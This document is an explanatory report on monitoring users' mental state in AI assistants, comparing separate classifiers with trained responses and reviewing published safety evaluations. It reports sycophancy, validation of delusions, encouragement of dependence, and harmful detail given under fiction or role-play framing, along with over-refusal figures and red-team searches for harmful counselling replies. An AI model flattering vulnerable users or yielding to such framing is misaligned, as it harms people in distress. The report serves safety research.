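# User-state monitoring as a separate safety layer in conversational AI assistants

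## What is user-state monitoring, and how does it differ from training a model's responses?

User-state monitoring uses automated systems to estimate, from what a person writes to an AI assistant, whether that person is in a condition relevant to safety. The condition, or *user state*, may be suicidal distress, delusional belief, mania, dependence on the assistant or an intent to harm someone else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run such systems on general-purpose assistants, because people bring their personal problems to the same products they use for work and study. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a UK survey of 2,028 people in which 33% reported using AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. Developers also protect these users by training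 the assistant itself to respond well.

An example shows why monitoring a user's state and training a model's responses are different jobs. Suppose a user planning a trip with an assistant mentions in passing that they can no longer see a reason to carry on. The assistant replies kindly, and the conversation returns to trains and hotels. Twenty messages later, the user asks how high a certain bridge is. Giving the height would be a good response to a stranger, but after this user's earlier remark, the question may be about suicide.

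A developer looking at this moment can ask whether the response is acceptable and how the user is doing. The answers are connected, since what counts as acceptable depends partly on how the user is doing, but one can be good when the other is bad. The assistant may withhold the height, speak gently and suggest a helpline, which is an acceptable response, and the user may still close the chat in as much danger as before. Or it may give a clumsy, over-anxious reply to a novelist who is fine.

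Often no single message is enough to show how a person is doing. Peart and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for help with coursework and mentions, over a long conversation, that they are sleeping badly, eating little and missing classes. The researchers worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios on depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. Each scenario contains five cues that together call for concern, though none amounts to a crisis on its own. They gave six models the same cues either in one message or scattered through an everyday conversation of 21 turns, and four of the six did far worse when the cues were scattered.

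### Training the responses

*Output training* changes how the model itself responds by rewarding responses that people or other models judge safe and helpful. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic described its use of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers during training and so makes it more likely to give similar ones. Anthropic determines what is appropriate using feedback from real people and data it generates based on its view of Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on what Claude should and should not do in sensitive conversations.

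Anthropic also steers Claude's replies with a system prompt, a set of instructions that Claude receives before every conversation. This is not strictly training, because it does not change the model's parameters. But it belongs with training in this comparison, since both change what the assistant writes.

The instructions can be quite specific. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of its models, covers almost exactly the case of the bridge. If someone mentions emotional distress and then asks for information that could be used for self-harm, such as information about bridges, tall buildings or medications, Claude should withhold it and address the distress. So output training does cover the opening example, but it is uncertain whether the model will still connect the two messages when twenty others come between them.

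OpenAI's approach is similar. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes detailed guides, called taxonomies, for three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the assistant. Each guide describes what such conversations look like and what counts as good and bad model behaviour in them. Clinicians wrote ideal responses and rated the model's. The training material therefore includes a description of the user's state, but the reward or rating is still given to a response.

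### The parts of a monitor

A *monitor* is a system, usually separate from the assistant, that reads conversations and estimates the user's state. The estimate commonly comes from a classifier, a model that assigns a text to a category or gives it a score. When the estimated risk passes a set threshold, the monitor produces a *flag*. The flag leads to an *intervention*, which can range from showing a helpline to notifying another person.

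Social services worked this way long before chatbots. Peart and colleagues describe the SafeLives DASH checklist, which UK practitioners use to identify high-risk cases of domestic abuse. A case with fourteen or more "yes" answers would normally go to a conference of several agencies, though practitioners may also refer a case on their own judgement. The number of "yes" answers is the estimate, fourteen is the threshold and the conference is the intervention.

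Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coach monitors clients and reports on 352,649 conversations with it. Each message from a client goes to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply, and the other looks for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. If the concern is low, the system checks in with the client and offers resources. If it is high, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist.

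Each of the three parts can be wrong while the others are right. Clinicians who reviewed the coach's conversations found that it was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. These clients were distressed, so the estimate had picked up something real, but the threshold was too low for an intervention as heavy as cutting off the conversation. Scult and colleagues report that after the company recalibrated the threshold, there were fewer needless interruptions and the system still detected serious cases. They give no figures for this, and three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy. Unlike a general-purpose assistant, the coach can also alert a therapist who already knows the client.

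### How the two differ in use

Output training involves grading a model's replies in the context of the conversation, while user-state monitoring uses the conversation to assess the user. Monitoring can therefore reveal something about the user's state even when every reply so far has been faultless.

Training and monitoring also happen at different times. The developer trains the model before release, and that training then influences each reply the model writes. A monitor runs during the conversation, as Grow Therapy's safety model does on every message, or afterwards, when a flag sends a transcript to a human reviewer.

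Memory is a less clear point of contrast. Reinforcement learning gives a model general habits but no record of any particular user. The assistant can take into account only what the user has revealed in the current chat, plus whatever a memory feature supplies. *Claude*, a risk assessment that the US non-profit Common Sense Media published in 2026 after tests with teenage accounts, shows the effect of this limit. Within one chat, Claude tended to consider earlier signs of distress when a later question looked innocuous. But testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking could open a new chat and get detailed information about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give them.

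A monitor runs outside the chat, so its operator could let it keep a record across conversations. This is optional, and a monitor without such a record, like the assistant, can't take earlier conversations into account. OpenAI has partly addressed this problem with *safety summaries*, which are short, temporary notes on earlier safety-relevant conversations that ChatGPT can use later.

User-state monitoring and response training differ most in what they can do outside the chat. A trained response can urge someone to call a helpline or a friend, but it can do nothing more unless the developer gives the model another tool. A flag from a monitoring system can start almost anything the provider has arranged. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), when the company detects users who are planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to a small team of human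 reviewers. The reviewers can ban accounts, and the company may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. OpenAI said it was not then referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

Developers also correct monitors and trained responses differently after release. To change a trained habit, they have to retrain the model and check that nothing else has shifted. They can correct a monitor by moving its threshold, which changes who gets flagged but not how the assistant talks. OpenAI began tuning the thresholds of the classifiers that block some of ChatGPT's outputs because they had sometimes rated content as less severe than it was. The difference is easy to exaggerate, though, because developers can also change an assistant's responses quickly by rewriting its system prompt.

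### Anthropic's protocol as a documented case

Anthropic's published protocol on suicidal ideation, suicide and self-harm describes the two kinds of safeguard under separate headings. One heading covers how the company trains Claude to respond to expressions of distress with empathy and to point people towards professionals and others they trust. The next two cover detection and then referral to crisis services.

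Anthropic describes automated systems in its consumer application that identify when a user may be expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. According to its December 2025 post, a small AI model called a classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai for moments when further resources could help. When the classifier detects such a moment, a banner appears with helplines for the user's region, supplied by ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis services. Anthropic states on its help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that the banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly".

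The estimate is the classifier's output for the conversation, and the intervention is the banner. Anthropic does not publish the threshold, but it says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. That is reasonable when the user can dismiss a mistaken banner with one click. It would be much harder to defend if the flag paused the conversation or alerted a relative.

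The classifier also covers more than the user's own state. Anthropic designed it to respond when a user asks how to help someone else in distress, and when a conversation involves fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. The user may be well in either case. A flag therefore means only that crisis resources may be useful, so counting every flag as a case of suicidal distress would overstate the number of cases.

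The protocol also does not cover delusion, mania or dependence. For delusion, the December post describes training and testing Claude's replies so that they do not encourage false beliefs. Anthropic addresses mania and psychosis through instructions in the system prompt. The company documents this work on Claude's responses, but no classifier for detecting users with these conditions.

Other developers divide the work similarly. OpenAI says it reduces risk in two ways, by training the model further and by changing its "product interventions". Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, an overview that followed a March 2026 workshop with AI companies and clinicians, sorts company practices into models, products and internal policies.

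### Content moderation and age prediction

Two other systems run on the same conversations and often use the same technology. One is content moderation, which checks whether text breaks rules. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that check for breaches of the company's Usage Policy during conversations. These classifiers are specially prompted or fine-tuned Claude models. If one detects a likely attempt to produce malware or spam, Anthropic can steer Claude's reply with added instructions, stop the reply, or warn the user and, in severe cases, close the account.

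User-state monitoring also differs from content moderation, which checks whether a message breaks a rule. A request for malware does so whatever the user's mood, and a moderator who has the text and the rule has most of what is needed to judge it. "I don't see the point any more" breaks no rule, but it may suggest distress. Monitoring has to infer the user's state from a partial record, and the facts that would confirm or refute that inference lie outside the chat. Partnership on AI warns that any assessment has low predictive power for real-world suicide and self-harm. The purpose differs too, because moderation protects other people and the service from the user, while a distress flag is supposed to help the user.

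Intent to harm others concerns both user-state monitoring and rule enforcement, because it is a state of the person and acting on it through the assistant breaks the rules. OpenAI therefore gives these conversations to reviewers trained on its usage policies. ChatGPT's output-blocking classifiers are separate from the assistant, but they are not user-state monitors because they examine the model's replies.

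Age prediction also infers something about the user, but age stays fixed for the length of any conversation. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over. If a user says in a chat that they are younger, its classifiers flag the statement for review, and in December 2025 the company was developing another classifier to detect subtler signs. Evidence about age accumulates over time, so a mention of homework in March is still relevant in May. Signs of despair become outdated, sometimes within an hour, and a monitor has to account for users who get worse and users who recover. An identity document can also settle a dispute about age, but no document can show that someone is not in crisis. Providers can still combine the two estimates, since they may respond sooner to signs of distress from a user they believe is a minor.

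### When the assistant itself notices

The two safeguards are harder to distinguish when developers train or instruct the assistant itself to look for distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an ordinary request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress, and that the company trained ChatGPT to make the connection. Anthropic's system prompt instructs Claude to watch for problems that become clear only as a conversation develops. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* states that when suicide-related content comes up, the company's assistant, Pi, will immediately acknowledge the user's distress and direct them to local crisis resources. A user could not tell from the response whether a separate classifier or the assistant had detected the problem.

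An assistant trained in this way must form some estimate of the user's state to adjust its reply. But that estimate only affects the reply. It does not produce a score that others can read or a threshold that the developer can adjust separately. Developers may also want the assistant not to state such estimates. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) instructs Claude to avoid claims about any individual's mental state, because Claude cannot verify what users tell it, but to share its concern openly if it notices signs of mania or psychosis. A monitor, by contrast, is built to estimate a user's mental state without such verification.

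A safety classifier and the assistant's own model can also respond differently to the same messages. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of real conversations on the mental-health app Ash, describes a user who had set up a private colour code for degrees of suicidal intent. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's safety classifier did not flag the messages because they contained nothing explicit about suicide. The assistant recognised the code and offered crisis resources. One case cannot establish which component detects risk better in general, but it shows that the assistant can catch a risk the dedicated classifier misses.

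This report calls a monitor *separate* if it is a component with its own threshold and actions. It may share its underlying technology with the assistant, as Anthropic's policy classifiers do, and it may pass its findings to the assistant. In practice, a monitor is separate if the developer could make it more or less sensitive without changing how the assistant talks, and if it could still act when the assistant's reply was wrong. Anthropic's banner, Grow Therapy's safety model and OpenAI's route to human review pass this test, but ChatGPT's trained attention to context does not. Safety summaries fall in between because a different model writes them, but they can affect the user only through ChatGPT's replies.

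## Why can a safely trained model still fail someone over a long conversation?

Output training has improved how assistants respond to people in distress. Some of the most detailed public figures are for OpenAI's 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI compared the updated model with the 15 August version, and clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

| Area | Estimated fall in non-compliant responses in real use | Compliant responses in automated tests, August and October versions | Fall in undesired responses against GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
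|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

A compliant response follows OpenAI's guide to good and bad behaviour in that kind of conversation. Training may not explain all of the fall shown in the self-harm row, because OpenAI introduced other safeguards over the same period.

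Each automated test contained more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and language models graded the responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built such tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

Building a test this way also exaggerates progress. If two equally good models each mishandle one conversation in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, the first would score 0% on a test made up entirely of its own failures, while the second would score about 90%. OpenAI's tests are less lopsided, but the rise from 27% to 92% is still a poor guide to how much the model improved.

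The clinicians' ratings point to a smaller but still large improvement. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can score these conversations.

The addendum's standard is also modest, because a response passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow, even if it doesn't help the user. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complained that the mental health measures for a later OpenAI model check only for policy violations. He also saw no improvement on those measures.

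### Where the scores fall

Anthropic's December 2025 tests on suicide and self-harm show where a well-trained model starts to struggle. The company ran them without Claude's system prompt, to see how the model behaves by default.

The simplest test used single messages with no earlier conversation. Some were clearly concerning, such as a user in crisis asking for methods of self-harm. Others were harmless, such as questions about suicide prevention research, or ambiguous, such as requests involving fiction. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clearly concerning messages and refused only 0.075% of the harmless ones.

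In multi-turn conversations, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1. On single messages, Opus 4.1 had scored 97.2%, less than two points away from Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the single-message results would have thought the older model nearly as safe.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could recover after a conversation had gone wrong. It had newer models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which users had shared through the feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of them poor. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. But when Anthropic used the same method to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of cases.

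These percentages are not directly comparable. Opus 4.5 scored higher at rescuing a conversation that had already gone wrong (91%) than at handling one from the start (86%), but the multi-turn test behind the 86% is more demanding. Claude has to ask clarifying questions where needed and offer resources without being overbearing, while neither refusing nor revealing too much. The sycophancy test also differs because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those in which Claude had responded badly. Some may have contained little to correct, which would make the 10% look worse than it is.

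A model can also score lower on longer conversations without getting worse as they go on, because each risky message is another chance to make a mistake. If a model handles each risky message correctly 98.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get through ten of them without a mistake about 87% of the time (0.986¹⁰ ≈ 0.87). Opus 4.5's multi-turn score was 86%. The match may be a coincidence, but the fall from 98.6% to 86% is not, on its own, evidence that safeguards weaken. The same calculation for Opus 4.1 gives 75%, but it scored 56%. Unless the conversations contained many more than ten risky messages, or the multi-turn grading was much stricter, accumulated errors don't fully explain the older model's score.

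### Newer models

The gap between single messages and conversations was still there in 2026. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, published in July, the company's policy experts wrote specifications of simulated users, with a persona, objectives and tactics. Another Claude model then played the user. The tested model passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. The suicide and self-harm results were:

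| Model | Single messages posing potential risk, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Whole conversations, Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.28% | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) | not available on Claude.ai |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
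| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |

Mythos 5 scored highest on single messages and lowest on conversations, though the margins of error are too wide to read much into the ranking. Independent errors are an even less likely explanation here, because at Opus 5's single-message rate, a conversation would need about 51 risky messages for such errors alone to lower the pass rate to 69%.

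Anthropic regularly updates these evaluations, so scores from different years do not measure the same thing, and later scores below Opus 4.5's 86% do not show that Claude has become less safe. Comparing scores across each row is more informative. Every model without a system prompt fell by at least 30 points across its row.

The company's experts also reported that Opus 5's replies were often long and circuitous, which could overwhelm someone who was struggling. The model sometimes suggested less harmful substitutes for self-harm, a strategy that clinicians dispute, and it speculated about diagnoses more often than Opus 4.8. It occasionally validated people's fears about seeking help while urging them to seek it. However, it was less likely than Opus 4.8 to tell users that it would always be there for them. Most of these faults are errors of judgement about what a particular person needs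 to hear, and few involve giving out forbidden information. A single-message test gives the model little opportunity to make such errors.

Newer models haven't improved steadily either. Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn safety tests. That result covers Anthropic's standard safety tests as a whole, not just those on suicide.

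OpenAI has moved its testing in the same direction. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reports significant gains on all of its tests of conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. These tests are much closer to the bridge problem than tests of isolated requests are, but OpenAI again chose difficult cases and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

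### Do safeguards weaken as a conversation grows?

In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The Ars Technica report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes this statement and OpenAI's example, in which ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

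"Degrade" is a slightly misleading word for this, because a long conversation changes the model's input but leaves its parameters the same. The model generates each reply from the conversation so far, and as that text grows, the early warning sign and the developer's instructions become a smaller part of it. The text may also look less and less like the examples from the model's safety training. This is a plausible explanation of what OpenAI observed, but the company's statement does not establish it.

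The admission is credible because OpenAI can examine its own conversations and had good reason not to concede the point during a lawsuit, but the company didn't say how often the safeguards fail. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with the teenager, six times as often as he did. This suggests that the subject came to dominate their conversations. But the count includes any attempts to direct him to help, so it can't be used to measure how often the safeguards failed.

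Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations it had chosen as likely to cause failures. When users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, the October version of GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor and better at staying safe as conversations went on. Developers can therefore reduce the effect of conversation length through further work on the model. But requests for instructions are relatively easy to handle, because the request itself shows the danger, even late in a conversation.

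Warning signs are harder to catch when they are scattered through a conversation, and most models handled them badly in the study by Peart and colleagues. The conversations in that study were short compared with those in the lawsuit. A model can fail such a test with every safety rule intact because it doesn't connect the signs and so doesn't detect that a rule applies. More training against harmful requests would do little to prevent this kind of failure.

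### Consistency with what came before

A model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If those replies accepted a false belief or encouraged a bad plan, the most natural continuation is to do so again. Anthropic says this is why its continued-conversation test is hard, because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them.

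The results suggest that developers can train a model to resist this pull, at least on some subjects. Opus 4.5 recovered far more often than Opus 4.1 in the self-harm conversations. In another Anthropic test, one Claude model acted out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges and another graded the replies. Opus 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for both sycophancy and encouraging delusions, but it rarely changed direction when it took over an older sycophantic conversation. A model that seldom starts flattering users may therefore still be poor at stopping once flattery has become the pattern.

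Anthropic attributes part of this result to a deliberate choice. It had trained the smaller Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and that model corrected course 37% of the time, but in testing the pushback sometimes felt excessive, so Anthropic reduced it in Opus 4.5. But a trained habit applies to every user. An entrepreneur who wants help refining a business idea may find constant pushback tiresome, while a person in a manic episode who is about to spend their savings on one may badly need it. No single amount suits both, and early in a conversation their messages could look much alike.

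Users' framing can have a similar effect. Anthropic found that, outside its mental health tests, Opus 5's failures in several risk areas were concentrated in requests that users presented as a mock-up, fiction or role play. In child safety tests, the model treated a request to research grooming tactics as well meant and gave detailed information in the context of prevention. It refused only later, once the bad intent had become more apparent.

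When a user has delusions, their framing of the conversation is the symptom. OpenAI published an example of the response it wants, set after many earlier messages. A frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts, and suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. Any assistant could write this in reply to a first message, but it is harder if the assistant has already discussed the aircraft as though they were real, because the right answer then contradicts its own earlier replies as well as the user.

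These tests support the idea that earlier replies and framing matter, but they don't measure how much. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to give a model the same final message after two versions of a conversation, one with good earlier replies and one with bad ones. Anthropic's continued conversations contain only the history that occurred.

### The same response to different people

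A response can also be harmless to most users and dangerous to a few. In Anthropic's review of conversations about disordered eating, Opus 5 calculated calorie totals and body mass index more often than earlier models did, to convince users that they were eating dangerously little. The figures were no more revealing than those from an online calculator, and someone planning an ordinary diet might have found them useful. But eating disorder experts advise against drawing attention to such numbers, and the warnings may have fed these users' preoccupation with them.

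Developers already adjust safety limits for age. OpenAI applies stricter limits on topics such as eating disorders and emotional reliance when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18, and it tests GPT-6 Astra separately against those limits. But age-based limits give no extra protection to adults who are vulnerable. The Decoder reports that experts warn chatbots can reinforce harmful thinking, particularly in people with a history of mental health problems.

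In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) searched for conversations in which a vulnerable client could draw harmful replies from a model acting as a counsellor. They built simulated clients from 58 psychological profiles, each with core beliefs and typical emotions and behaviour. The client and counsellor talked for up to ten turns, and a judge model rated the harm from 1 to 5. If the rating was below 2, another step rewrote the client's approach, for example by emphasising past failures, distress or low confidence, and the conversation ran again. The researchers allowed up to five rounds.

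This search produced harmful conversations in 91.4% to 99.7% of attempts across eight models. The figures show how easily a determined search can find a failure, but they are very weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The criterion for success was also fairly lenient. The same small model, GPT-4o mini, played the client, revised the attacks and judged the results, though the researchers found that its judgements agreed strongly with those of human annotators.

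The models failed most often by encouraging dependence, treating normal emotions as disorders, and distorting or dismissing the client's experience. Abusive language and false statements were harder to elicit. A filter for forbidden content might catch abuse, but it could easily miss a series of warm, reassuring messages that gradually lead a lonely person to rely on the assistant.

Lee and colleagues do not isolate the effect of vulnerability, because the counsellor's replies changed along with the client. A direct test would hold the reply fixed and ask clinicians to rate it for users in different circumstances. The developers' tests described above do not do this either. They score each response in the context of its conversation, so the score can't reflect a user's vulnerability if the conversation contains no sign of it. The same reply can almost certainly affect two people differently,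 but it is much less certain how many responses that pass current tests would fail for a vulnerable user.

### What the failures call for

Better use of context would help with all of these problems. An assistant needs to connect a question about a bridge with an earlier remark, recognise that its own replies have gone wrong and adjust to what it can learn about the person. Where that context should come from is still an open question.

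The assistant may be able to avoid many of these failures without a separate monitor. When Anthropic added the Claude.ai system prompt, Opus 5's score on whole conversations rose from 69% to 90%, and Fable 5's from 58% to 96%. The prompt gave the models better instructions but no separate estimate of the user's state. Refusals of harmless single messages about suicide and self-harm also rose, but only from 0.09% to 0.45% for Opus 5. The gains may be somewhat overstated, since Anthropic revised the prompt to correct faults it had seen in testing. Even so, anyone who cites the failures of a model without a system prompt to justify a monitor should first explain why a better prompt wouldn't be enough.

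Instructing the assistant might not be enough, for two reasons. Instructions cannot supply information the assistant doesn't have, such as what the user said in another chat. And an assistant that tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies may have trouble detecting errors in them. A monitor did not write those replies, so it has less to stay consistent with. This hypothesis is reasonable, but none of the tests above compares an instructed assistant with a separate monitor.

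The comparison would have to run the same model through the same conversations, once with a monitor's findings and once with equally good instructions and the same history. OpenAI did something close to the first half when it tested GPT-6 Astra on the difficult conversations both alone and with "safety context", a safeguard that combines signs of risk from several conversations. Such a test can show whether the extra information helps. Showing that a separate monitor must provide it would require evidence that the assistant does worse even with access to the same information.

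## How does a monitor follow a person's condition from message to message?

A monitor updates its estimate of a person's condition as messages arrive. Its developer has to decide which states to detect, how to score each message, and how to combine the new score with earlier ones. The developer also needs a rule for lowering the estimate, since people recover. Most of this is simple arithmetic, but small choices can change who the monitor flags.

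### Choosing what to detect

Each state needs a definition narrow enough to apply to a few lines of text. Mind Companion, an experimental therapy agent with a talking avatar, sorts each client statement into one of three categories. "Crisis" covers suicidal thoughts and intent to self-harm. "Unsafe to interact" covers active delusions, hallucinations and mania, because talking to a language model may make these worse. Everything else is "safe". In *Mind Companion*, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) instruct the classifier to separate what clients are experiencing now from what is past or under control. A client who mentions taking medication for schizophrenia is classified as safe, but one who wonders why people treat them normally when they are already dead gets a risk score of 0.85.

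Dependence is harder to define this way, because a single affectionate message doesn't indicate it. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) score the assistant's replies instead. They argue that psychological harm depends on a user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations, so a provider's logs can't show it, though the logs do show what the assistant wrote. The researchers define eight risky behaviours, including claiming to have emotions, asking users to stay for the assistant's own sake and promising to agree with them whatever the evidence. Scoring replies also reduces the need to label users' private messages.

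This approach can't replace a monitor of the user's state, though, because it has nothing to detect when the replies are faultless.

### Scoring each message

A keyword rule is the method that needs the least computation. It checks a message against a list of words or patterns in less than a millisecond. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, built a filter of this kind to catch users trying to manipulate a model. It caught none of the attacks in two datasets that deliberately used innocent language.

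People can express distress just as indirectly. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. He had asked it, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" A list of words about suicide would miss that question and would flag many people who are only exaggerating. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) includes a separate check for metaphor in its detector's instructions, with an example of a user exaggerating about homework.

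A small classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise phrases that nobody thought to list. Akpinar and colleagues convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. For each behaviour, a logistic regression then gives every number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. On replies that a person had labelled, 76% of the classifier's flags were correct and it found 74% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. The researchers chose these replies to include plenty of cases, so the figures don't apply to ordinary use. A larger neural network ranked the replies no better.

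Developers can also ask a large language model to judge the text. Akpinar and colleagues' judge did slightly better than their classifier, with 80% of its flags correct and 78% of cases found. But they asked it about each behaviour separately, three times over, which took 24 calls per reply. To reduce the number of calls, they tried a cascade in which the classifier screens every reply, the judge checks only the suspicious ones, and a reply is flagged only if both agree. The cascade raised the share of correct flags to 86%, still found 76% of cases and needed 73% fewer calls. On a sample of everyday conversations, where risky replies were rarer, it needed 97% fewer. However, the judge can't correct cases the classifier misses, because it never sees them.

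A judge that reads the whole transcript can connect remarks that are far apart, which a score for a single message cannot do. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) gave GPT-4o mini complete conversations of eight user turns, some of which built up to misuse. The model separated the harmful conversations from the harmless ones perfectly, and each conversation took one to three seconds to judge and cost about $0.0003. However, the researchers had generated the conversations from templates, and real ones are messier. To catch a problem as it develops, a developer would also have to rerun the judge on the growing transcript after every message.

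When a language model reads a transcript, an early impression can influence how it judges everything after it. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) therefore withheld the conversation history from its judge. Language models may also take fiction literally. When Akpinar and colleagues applied their judge to replies from Replika, a companion app, it flagged 27% for claiming to have a physical body. Most of the flagged replies contained role-play actions between asterisks. The trained classifiers flagged fewer, but their training examples had excluded role play, so it isn't clear which method was right.

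### Reading the assistant's probabilities and activations

The methods above work on text. A developer who runs the model can also use the numbers it computes while producing that text. At each step, a language model computes *activations*, its internal representation of the text so far, and uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The model computes both anyway, so using them for monitoring takes little extra computation.

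As the assistant writes a reply, Park and colleagues' system, GAUGE, records how likely each word on a fixed list of emotional words is to come next, whether or not the assistant uses it. GAUGE then averages the logarithms of each word's probabilities over the reply. This gives one number per word, and together the numbers form a vector, z.

GAUGE compares this vector with a reference vector, λ, which the researchers build beforehand from labelled dialogues. They move λ towards the vector of each harmful dialogue and away from the vector of each safe one. The main score, *negative risk shift*, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, cos(λ, z). It is high when the reply leans towards the same emotional words as the harmful examples. A second score, *absolute risk potential*, compares each word's value with its usual level, so it can detect a conversation that stays bleak without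 getting bleaker.

The researchers tested GAUGE with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on DiaSafety, a set of dialogues in which the harm mostly depends on context. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful dialogue scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. GAUGE reached 0.67, so it put about a third of these pairs in the wrong order. Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, reached 0.59.

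GAUGE appears to do far better on MinorBench, a set of requests unsuitable for children. It missed only 6% of them, against 97% for Llama Guard. But Park and colleagues don't report how many harmless requests GAUGE would have stopped at the same threshold, so the low miss rate could partly come from blocking too much.

GAUGE measures the assistant's response and its likely emotional effect, but does not estimate the user's condition. It also tracks changes only within a single reply, so a developer would still have to combine the scores of successive replies to follow someone across a conversation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that GAUGE may score a supportive sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" as risky because it makes negative words more likely, and that it may miss slang and emoji.

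A monitor can use the model's activations to learn more about the user. Researchers train a *linear probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to recognise a particular kind of text. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports probes for every layer of four models, trained on several hundred social media posts. On one of its two datasets, the best probes mostly missed self-harm posts that used figurative language, referred to pop culture or mentioned legal cases or news.

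*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) uses probes to estimate the user's distress on a three-level scale after every turn. The researchers warn that the probes show how the model interprets the user's state, which may differ from how the user feels. The model tended to rate distress higher than human raters did. A probe like this could help explain why an assistant responds as it does, but a monitor that relied on it would repeat the assistant's misreadings.

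Probes can also react to how a text sounds. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests. The probes ranked requests about as well on later versions of a model as on the original, which would save developers some retraining. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A user who says a deadline is killing them could easily set off a distress probe with the same fault.

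| Method | Input | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | One message | Almost none | Under a millisecond | Misses indirect language and flags exaggeration |
| Small classifier | An embedding of one message | One embedding and a short calculation | Usually well under a second | Misses kinds of language absent from its training |
| Language model reading the transcript | The whole conversation | One or more model calls per check, rising with length | 1–3 seconds for eight user turns | Carries over early impressions and may take role play literally |
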